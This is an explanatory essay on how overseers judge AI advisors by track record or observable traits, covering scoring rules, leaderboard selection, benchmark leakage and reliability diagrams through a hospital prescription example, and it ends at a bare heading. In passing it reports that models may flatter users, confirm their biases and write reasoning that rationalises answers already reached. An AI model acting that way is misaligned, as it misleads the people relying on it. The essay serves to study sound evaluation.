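# Trusting an AI advisor: its track record or its observable traits

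## The overseer's problem and two kinds of evidence

People who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) often have to act on answers they cannot fully check. A doctor may ask a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) about a rare drug interaction, or a ministry may ask one to forecast next year's tax receipts. Two kinds of evidence, which can conflict, help them judge how far to rely on the answer. One is how often the system has been right on similar questions. The other is facts about the system itself, such as its size, who built it and how they trained it.

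The difficulty is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Language models have made it routine. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on such systems' output without verifying its accuracy.

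### An advisor, an overseer and a hospital

An *advisor* is an AI system or a person whose judgment someone else uses in making a decision. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to act on that judgment. The overseer's problem is having to act on the judgment without being able to redo it, because they lack the knowledge or the time. A pharmacist, for example, may know enough to work through any case herself, but if she had time to do that for every case, she wouldn't need an advisor.

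Suppose a hospital's software flags unusual prescriptions, and someone must decide whether each flagged prescription needs changing. The hospital can ask two advisors. Advisor A is a new, large model from a well-known developer. Advisor B is an older, small model. Senior pharmacists have gone back over some past cases without looking at what the advisors answered, and by their verdicts A was right in 19 of 20 cases and B in 540 of 600. (The hospital kept the verdicts on B's cases but not the patient notes behind them, so it cannot simply put the same 600 to A.)

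The pharmacists' verdicts are the *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome used to score an advisor's answer. Each advisor's scored answers make up its *track record*. The size, age and developer of each model are *observable traits*, which anyone can know without scoring any answers. The *domain* is the set of questions over which a track record is supposed to hold, in this case flagged prescriptions at this hospital. If A's developer has published a high score for A on a medical licensing exam, that score is also a track record, but in a different domain.

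Advisor A has been right 95% of the time and advisor B 90%. If A had missed one more case, the two rates would be equal, but one more miss by B would have lowered its rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

*Reliance* is whether the overseer accepts, adjusts or rejects the advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, distinguishes reliance from trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as behaviour. An operator can trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, accordingly recommends that evaluators observe whether people follow and verify the advice, as well as what they think of it.

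People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. That looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

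*Warranted trust* is trust that matches how reliable the advisor is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter test, under which trust is warranted only if the system's reliability causes it. Making the system worse would then, in principle, lower the trust. The paper's example is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. A generous budget may well have paid for both a good interface and a good model, and then the trust does no harm. It still fails the test because it would survive if the model got worse. The first definition leaves open whether a mere correlate of reliability, such as a famous developer, can be good enough evidence, which is much of what is in dispute.

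### Goldman's five sources

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe and has no useful opinion of her own. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, points out that she could try to settle the issue herself or try to judge how reliable the experts are. It adds that the first option is unpromising because she lacks the experts' training. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts themselves. He lists five sources, and each has some counterpart for an AI system.

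The novice can listen to the experts' *arguments*. Most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman allows the inference but warns that practised debaters can look well informed through polish alone. For an AI system, the counterpart is the reasoning it writes out with its answer. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google's AI laboratories, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call for AI agents to supply an audit trail that gives the evidence behind a claim, the criteria for vetting it, and the conditions under which the conclusion would fail. They concede that the reasoning current models display can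 be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already reached. Language models also produce polished text easily, so Goldman's warning applies more strongly to them.

*Agreement* among further experts looks like a matter of counting heads. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why it is not. Let H be the claim that a prescription needs changing. When expert X asserts H, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

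P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false).

If expert Y then asserts H as well, she should multiply again, by

P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose X asserts H in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of those where it is false. When X asserts H, the overseer's odds on H go up ninefold. If Y is just as reliable, works independently and also asserts H, the combined increase is 81-fold. If Y only repeats X, the second fraction equals 1, so the odds stay at nine times what they were, and a thousand more people like Y would not change them. An imperfect copy also adds nothing if he is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. An overseer of AI can similarly ask several models, or the same model several times. Marchal and colleagues worry that systems built on overlapping data, with similar objectives,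 will converge in their behaviour. If models share their mistakes, agreement among three may be little better evidence than one model's answer.

Goldman treats *credentials* as a special case of asking other experts. A degree is a sign that established members of a field found the holder's methods and knowledge acceptable. The closest equivalents for an AI system are its developer's name, its version and its training data, and Marchal and colleagues propose that agents carry these details in a cryptographically secure form. This would establish a system's identity but, unlike a medical degree, would not show that anyone had examined it. They also propose something closer to a licence, where a system would have to meet agreed thresholds of competence in each field before wide deployment, perhaps in tests that experts supervise.

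Evidence about *interests* is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have similar commercial interests. If a model learned in training to please its users, it also has something very like an interest, whether or not anyone intended it. Marchal and colleagues write that present systems pursue accuracy largely to satisfy an external demand, such as a reward signal, and that agents may flatter users and confirm their biases.

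The remaining source is the expert's *track record*, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. He argues that she can score answers in a field she does not know, because some answers she cannot check now can be checked later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. If someone repeatedly makes correct predictions on questions with too many possible answers for luck to explain the success, the novice can infer expertise without acquiring any. Goldman admits that a juror has no chance to collect the records of two rival witnesses. AI systems are easier to test. Where old cases survive in full, an overseer can put several hundred of them to a model in an afternoon, which would be impractical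 with an expert witness.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine differently. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

A track record is evidence of performance. Observable traits bear on process and purpose, though less directly than Lee and See had in mind. They were writing about systems such as autopilots and plant controllers, whose operators could hope to understand roughly what the algorithm did. A language model's size and training method do not reveal how it will reason about a particular dose, so an overseer can only guess from how other models of that kind have turned out. Anthropic, the developer of the model Claude, publishes a constitution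 that sets out its vision for the model, but warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect those ideals. An overseer can learn from such a text what the developer was aiming at, but needs evidence of performance to judge how close the developer came.

Some evidence falls between a track record and an observable trait. Jacovi and colleagues group a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses with her degree from a rigorous school, since both rest on someone having tested her. They contrast both with a doctor who earns trust by citing respectable studies for her claims. On this view, a credential is a second-hand track record, because an examiner has seen the answers even though the overseer has not. Its value as evidence depends on what the examiner asked.

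The three bases of trust need not develop in a fixed order. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of what a system was for and began with a high level of trust in its purpose. Early on, operators may have little performance to judge and only a clear statement of purpose to rely on. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. But stable trust is not necessarily warranted, since a developer's reputation, a careful manual and a sensible stated purpose may all reassure an overseer about a model that gets prescriptions wrong.

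### Answers that anyone can check

Sometimes the overseer needs neither the record nor the traits. Suppose a model writes a mathematical proof in the formal language of a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. The overseer can run the checker, and then it doesn't matter how large the model is or that its last ten proofs failed. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust is not at issue when the user takes no risk in trusting. A little risk remains here, because the overseer now relies on the checker and has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one she wanted proved. But both are much easier to verify than a long proof.

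In Goldman's terms, such an answer becomes open to the novice before she acts on it, whereas she has to wait for the eclipse. A senior pharmacist can redo any one of the flagged prescriptions beforehand, but that takes up the time the advisor was supposed to save. So the hospital can check only some answers and has to decide about the rest on other grounds.

### Record, traits, or one and then the other

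The argument for judging an advisor by its record alone is that the overseer wants accuracy, and everything else is at best a sign of it. *Evaluating expertise*, an online essay on choosing between experts, calls this treating the expert as a black box. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which the owner of an AI-enabled washing machine learns how far to believe its estimate of the running time by comparing estimates with actual times. She doesn't need a theory of how the machine works or an opinion of its manufacturer. But *Evaluating expertise* acknowledges that records are sometimes incomplete or do not exist yet. If a developer replaces its model overnight, for example, the overseer has a new advisor with no record.

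People judge most software by how the developer made it. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) observes that professional developers invest in practices meant to ensure that a program is fit for its purpose, and that people trust those developers and their processes. Lee and See make a similar point about engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing anything about the individual. *Evaluating expertise* argues that someone who knows which properties make an expert accurate can better estimate how far the expertise will generalise, and that an accuracy percentage alone does not help with this. Marchal and colleagues add that if AI comes to outperform human knowledge in some field, evaluators will have to assess qualities of the process, such as whether the reasoning is testable and consistent,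 instead of the accuracy of the output.

Anyone who defends this position has to explain how we know that a given trait goes with accuracy. For human experts, Goldman suggests starting with those whose records a novice has verified, then giving credit to the people they trained. Similar reasoning presumably applies to a new model from a developer whose earlier models did well. But this still requires someone to have scored answers, even if they were not this advisor's.

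The overseer can also start from the traits and shift to the record as scored answers accumulate. This gives her a basis for judgment from the first day and lets her change her mind. It is also harder, because she has to decide at the outset how much weight to give the traits and how many checked answers should outweigh them. If she gives the traits too much weight, she will keep trusting a famous developer's model through a long run of mistakes, and if she gives them too little, twenty lucky answers will determine her judgment.

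At the hospital, someone who judges by traits would probably choose A. People who judge by track record could disagree with each other, since A has the higher rate and B the longer record. Someone who combines the two would start by expecting more of A, then have to ask whether 20 answers are enough to confirm that, and whether 540 right out of 600 should outweigh a modest first opinion of B. To calculate this, the hospital would need to know how often models like A and models like B are right, and it does not have those figures.

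## How past answers become a track record

Someone has to choose the questions, collect the answers and decide which are correct before the hospital can say how often any model is right. Each step can raise or lower the measured accuracy even if the model doesn't change.

### Collecting and marking the answers

The questions should come from the hospital's intended use, so the simplest method is to draw at random from everything its software flags over, say, three months. Cases that pharmacists remember are a poor sample, because people remember the odd ones. Public tests can be lopsided too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that half of the 6,402 questions they examined from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, came from a single database of armed conflicts.

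The advisor then has to give its answers before the truth is known. According to Paleka and colleagues, the best way to test forecasts is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers afterwards. That can take years, so researchers often use *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events as if it were some past date. Backtesting can accidentally reveal the answers. For example, a question from 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Search tools can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date acquired that association only in 2021.

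Whoever decides the correct answer should do so without seeing the advisor's answer, as the senior pharmacists did. Someone who has just read the advisor's confident answer may lean towards it, and the verdict then partly depends on the answer it is meant to check. Verdicts can still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one AI search tool that researchers used to settle forecasting questions. If 3% of the verdicts in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect advisor will score 97%.

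### Scoring probabilities

If an advisor answers only yes or no, its score is the share it gets right. If it gives probabilities, that share ignores how confident it was, because a correct answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. The Brier score and the logarithmic score take the stated probability into account. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the average of ln p for events that happen and ln(1 − p) for events that don't. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

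Suppose an advisor gives the probability that each of three flagged prescriptions needs changing.

| Stated probability | Needed changing? | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| 0.2 | no | 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| **Average** | | **0.18** | **−0.51** |

An advisor that said 50% every time would get 0.25 and −0.69, so this one did somewhat better than that.

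Both scores reward honesty, in the sense that an advisor does best on average by stating what it believes. Suppose it believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the stated probability p, and it is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also highest when p = q. Statisticians call such scores *strictly proper*.

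Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, an advisor that believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p and would do best by claiming 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had this problem with its Brier Index, a version of the Brier score rescaled to be easier to read. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index amounts to plain distance. The institute published a correction and explained why the ForecastBench ranking was unaffected.

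The two proper scores differ most in how they treat false certainty. If the advisor had said 99% for the second prescription, its squared error would have doubled to 0.98, while its logarithmic score would have dropped from −1.20 to −4.61. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. That may suit a hospital, where a confident mistake can kill someone, but it makes the score sensitive to wrong verdicts. Paleka and colleagues show that when a constant share of the verdicts is wrong, an advisor can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting its true ones.

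### Difficulty and baselines

Advisor B was right in 540 of 600 cases. Suppose 510 of the 600 prescriptions needed no change. Leaving every prescription alone would then have been right 85% of the time, which makes B's 90% much less impressive. B may still be useful if its extra 30 correct answers include the dangerous prescriptions, so the hospital should count missed dangers and false alarms separately.

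When answers are probabilities, the usual baseline is a forecaster that always states the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If the base rate is b, this forecaster's expected Brier score is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Averages over mixed questions can therefore mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with equal numbers of coin flips and these rarer events. One forecaster foresees every rare event but has no insight into the coin flips, and it scores about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but gets its coin-flip score down to 0.15. It averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better. An overseer who worries mainly about rare disasters would still want the first forecaster.

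Advisors are even harder to compare when they answered different questions, because A's 20 cases may have been easier than B's 600. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, points out this problem in ForecastBench's human benchmark. Good Judgment's "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and AI systems have since been answering others. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison.

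ForecastBench tries to address this gap by estimating how hard each question was. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, the difficulty of a question taken from a prediction market is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If the market gave 80% to an event that then happened, the difficulty is 0.04. An advisor that said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and beats the market by 0.03, while one that copied the price gains nothing. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes estimating the difficulty of events and the skill of forecasters together, so that forecasters don't look skilled just because they picked easy events. The hospital has no prediction market for prescriptions, so it would do better to give both advisors the same new set of cases.

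### What a sample can establish

An advisor that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly could still be well short of perfect accuracy. If its accuracy is a and the questions are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability a²⁰, which equals 5% when a is about 0.86. A less accurate advisor would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run, so about 86% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the advisor's accuracy.

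By the same method, A's 19 out of 20 gives a lower bound of about 78%, and B's 540 out of 600 gives about 88%. A has the higher observed rate, but the hospital can rule out a much wider range of low true rates for B. Even a fair sample of 20 cases leaves A's true rate very uncertain, so these bounds don't show that B is better.

If an advisor makes no errors in n trials, the upper bound on its error rate e, at 95% confidence, comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An advisor with no errors in 300 cases therefore has an upper bound of about 1%, and lowering the bound to about 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error.

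### Failures too rare to test for

A hospital might accept one wrong answer in a hundred but only one fatal answer in a million. Under the 3/n rule, it would need three million cases without a fatal error to show that an AI advisor meets the second limit. At 100 flagged prescriptions a day, collecting those cases would take 82 years.

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software, and two papers from 1993 describe it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy and checking only its outputs would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

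Faster testing can shorten the wait in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system took one input a day in use, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. A language model that advises on prescriptions is closer to this case than to an autopilot, since it can work through years of cases in a day. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. The hospital can therefore test the model only as fast as its pharmacists can check the answers.

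In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result using Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure, she can give it a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without failure. To give it the same chance of running another billion hours, she must first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

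They then ask whether other evidence, much of it observable traits, could fill the gap. One candidate is the developer's method. If it has succeeded in all n past projects, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next project meets the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. This assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Another candidate is mathematical proof, but proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining a good development history with a long clean test justifies more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand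 has to more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because verifying that programs fail independently takes the same impossible amount of testing. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, independently, a system that followed the majority would fail about three times in a trillion. But they cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

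Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in designing systems that don't rely on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow plants to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A hospital could likewise keep a simple dose limit that applies whatever the advisor recommends. Testing can support an ordinary claim, such as that the advisor is right nine times in ten, but it can't show that the advisor will almost never give a catastrophic answer.

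### Picking the winner

So far the record has belonged to one advisor, chosen before the test. If the overseer instead tests many advisors and keeps the best, a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy. An advisor that is 70% accurate has only a 3.5% chance of scoring 18 or more out of 20. With 100 such advisors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.965¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. The winner appears to be 90% accurate, but it will average 14 right on the next 20 questions.

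This is *regression to the mean*, and it also occurs when the advisors differ in accuracy. Suppose 95 of the 100 are 70% accurate and five are 90% accurate. On average, about 3.4 of the 95 will score 18 or more, and so will about 3.4 of the five. A high scorer is therefore about as likely to be a 70% advisor as a 90% one. As a group, the high scorers will average about 80% on new questions, although each scored at least 90% on the test. Past scores are still informative, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that human forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate. But the overseer shouldn't treat the winning score as the winner's true accuracy. She can retest the winner on new questions or use a longer test from the start. On a 100-question test, if all 100 advisors were 70% accurate, the chance that any of them would score 90 or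 more is about one in 6,000.

A contest can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that answers many questions about 2025 before the American election of 2024. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners. A forecaster that treats one result as certain will do badly half the time and may well come first the other half. Proper scores reward honesty on average, but they don't remove the incentive to gamble when only first place counts.

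The public usually sees only a developer's best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score, and it counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor on the site, which may bias what they say about other companies' motives. This matters less for the experiment, since a gap between identical copies can only be noise.

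Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on a different board, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence, even assuming the developer hadn't picked the best of several variants. For the other three, they asked how many hidden variants the developer could have tried before the lead stopped counting as evidence. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies get nearly the same score on the same fixed test, so picking the best one raises the score little. In their illustrative scenarios, picking the best of 27 related variants inflates the score about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. One of the three leads stops counting as evidence if the developer tried as few as three variants. Outsiders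 can't tell whether it did, because the losing variants and their scores are private.

### Questions the model has already seen

A score also loses its meaning if the model learned the test questions in training. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), training data may include the test files, exercises modelled on the questions, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through them, and some developers add test items on purpose. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases.

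*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, along with their reference solutions and, in one case, a spelling mistake. DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9%.

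The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions unaided. It may also be too lenient on a model that has learned a test's content but doesn't recite it, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no leaks does not prove that the training data is clean.

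Backtested forecasts have a subtler version of the problem, since a model may have read about an event without ever seeing the question. The usual check compares scores on events before and after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data end. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) similarly compared earlier and later questions on five leading models, but used only events after the cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still failed. Models legitimately know more about the period just before the cutoff, so their forecasts get worse with distance from it, which looks just like leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from leakage. An assessor needs something more, such as a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or a similar model whose training data stop earlier.

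A little leakage can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leaked information, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

### What makes a record verified

An overseer who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether any of this has happened. A record deserves to be called verified when someone with no stake in the result chose the questions and kept them from the developer, the scorers did not know whose answers they were marking, and the record includes every attempt, even those by variants the developer dropped. Singh and colleagues ask Chatbot Arena to meet the last condition by publishing every submitted model's score permanently, with no option to withdraw it.

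The hospital's own records meet this standard fairly well. The pharmacists gave their verdicts blind, and the patient notes were presumably never on the web. The hospital should still find out how A's 20 cases were chosen. The developer's figure for A on the medical licensing exam comes from a much larger test, but the developer chose the exam and reported the result. The questions may also have been in the training data, and nobody outside the company knows how many versions of A it tested on the exam before the one it reported.

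## Reading a reliability diagram

An accuracy rate applies to a whole batch of answers, but a pharmacist has to decide about one prescription at a time. If the advisor gives a probability with each answer, she could accept the confident answers and recheck the rest. This works only if the advisor is calibrated, meaning, for example, that when it gives prescriptions an 80% chance of needing a change, about 80% of them do. A *reliability diagram* is a plot for checking calibration.

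### Two hundred forecasts in five groups

Suppose the hospital tries a third model, advisor C, on its intensive care wards, where nearly half the flagged prescriptions need changing. For each of 200 prescriptions, C states a probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% that it needs changing. The senior pharmacists give their verdicts blind, as before. The hospital then groups the prescriptions by the probability C stated and calculates the share of each group that needed changing.

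| Stated probability | Cases | Needed changing | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |
| **All** | **200** | **90** | **45%** | |

A reliability diagram shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each group. A perfectly calibrated advisor's points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. C's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. When C gave a probability of 10%, 20% of the prescriptions needed changing, and when it gave 90%, only 75% did. Both errors are overconfidence, because C's probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the observed frequencies are. An underconfident advisor has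 the opposite pattern. For example, 15% of the prescriptions it rates at 30% might need changing, and 85% of those it rates at 70%. If all the points lie above the diagonal, the advisor's probabilities are too low.

In tests of language models, the model often answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right. The vertical axis then shows the share of answers that were right, so overconfidence always puts the points below the diagonal.

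*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0 + 40 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.09.

C's probabilities are therefore off by nine percentage points on average. If an advisor uses many different probabilities, the assessor sorts them into ranges, called bins, and compares each bin's average stated probability with its observed frequency.

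### Splitting the Brier score

C's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, is 0.214. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split this score into three parts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, state the formula for an advisor that uses a limited set of probabilities. Let group k contain n cases out of N, with stated probability p and observed frequency o, and let b be the base rate over all cases. Then

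Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(p − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − b)² + b(1 − b),

where the sums run over the groups. The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is confusingly named, because it measures the distance from the diagonal and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies spread out around the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. For C, the terms are:

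- reliability: (60 × 0.10² + 40 × 0.05² + 20 × 0² + 40 × 0.10² + 40 × 0.15²) / 200 = 0.0100
- resolution: (60 × 0.25² + 40 × 0.10² + 20 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.15² + 40 × 0.30²) / 200 = 0.0435
- uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

And 0.0100 − 0.0435 + 0.2475 = 0.2140, as it should.

An advisor that gives 45% for every prescription would have a single point on its diagram, exactly on the diagonal, and an ECE of zero. But its resolution would also be zero, so its Brier score would be 0.2475, worse than C's. The advisor wouldn't help a pharmacist decide which prescriptions to look at first.

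The opposite failing, good resolution with bad calibration, is easier to repair. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a close relative of Murphy's formula to compare rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, in the summer of 2016. The European weather centre's set of 52 simulations separated wet days from dry ones better than a reference forecast based on past climate (a resolution of 0.044 against 0.032). Yet its Brier score was worse, at 0.266 against 0.234, and also worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate every day. When the simulations gave a chance of rain between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. Replacing every stated probability with the frequency observed for its bin would have lowered the score for the whole summer to 0.200. The same kind of correction would let the hospital read C's 90% as 75% and its 10% as 20%, but it would not help the advisor that always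 says 45%. The hospital ought to test the correction on new cases before relying on it.

### Noise, bins and hidden groups

When a bin has few cases, luck can move its point a long way. C gave only 20 prescriptions a 50% chance of needing a change. If C were perfectly calibrated, between 6 and 14 of them would need changing about 95% of the time, so the point could fall anywhere from 30% to 70%, and C's perfect result in that group is weak evidence. At 90%, a calibrated advisor would usually see between 32 and 39 of its 40 cases need changing, and C had 30. At 70%, the range is 22 to 33, and C had 24. The hospital therefore has good evidence that C overclaims at 90%, but not that it overclaims at 70%.

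Dimitriadis and colleagues draw such ranges on the diagram as *consistency bands* around the diagonal, which show where a calibrated advisor's points could plausibly fall. They also offer *confidence bands* around the plotted curve, which show what true frequencies would fit the data. Both assume the cases are independent or at least interchangeable. Forty prescriptions by the same mistaken doctor would break that assumption and make the bands too narrow.

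The diagram also depends on the choice of bins. For another of the Niamey forecasts, it changes drastically between 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. ECE also depends on the bins. If the hospital put all 200 of C's forecasts into one bin, the average stated probability would be 46% and the observed frequency 45%. C's ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, because its errors at the two ends would cancel. Very narrow bins tend to exaggerate the error. With ten cases in a bin near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated advisor will miss the diagonal by about 12 points on average.

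Dimitriadis and colleagues propose using the data to choose the bins. Their method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each in its own bin. Wherever the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. For example, suppose forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% have the outcomes no, yes, no, yes and yes. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Because the frequency drops between 30% and 40%, the method merges those two into a bin with a frequency of one half, after which the sequence never falls. Two assessors with the same data will get the same diagram. The method assumes that events to which the advisor gives higher probabilities happen at least as often as those to which it gives lower ones. If that is false, the method draws a flat stretch where the true curve dips.

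A reliability diagram that combines different kinds of cases can hide errors, however well the bins are chosen. Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 prescriptions a 70% probability of needing a change, and 70 of them do. The point lies exactly on the diagonal. But 50 of the prescriptions are for children, and 45 of those need changing, compared with 25 of the 50 for adults. So the advisor's 70% is much too low for children and much too high for adults, which the combined diagram cannot show.

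Language models make opposite errors on different tasks. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had four models, now old, predict facts about people and things from 31 tabular datasets. A model's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal on some tasks and almost entirely below it on others. Pooling such tasks could produce a diagram that looks well calibrated even though the model is poorly calibrated on each task.

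The remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each group that matters, such as children, kidney patients or patients taking a particular class of drug. This requires more data. If the hospital splits C's 200 cases among four wards and five bins, each bin has ten cases on average, and the bands become very wide. The hospital would do best to choose in advance the few groups where a miscalibrated probability could do the most harm, and collect enough cases for each.

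### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

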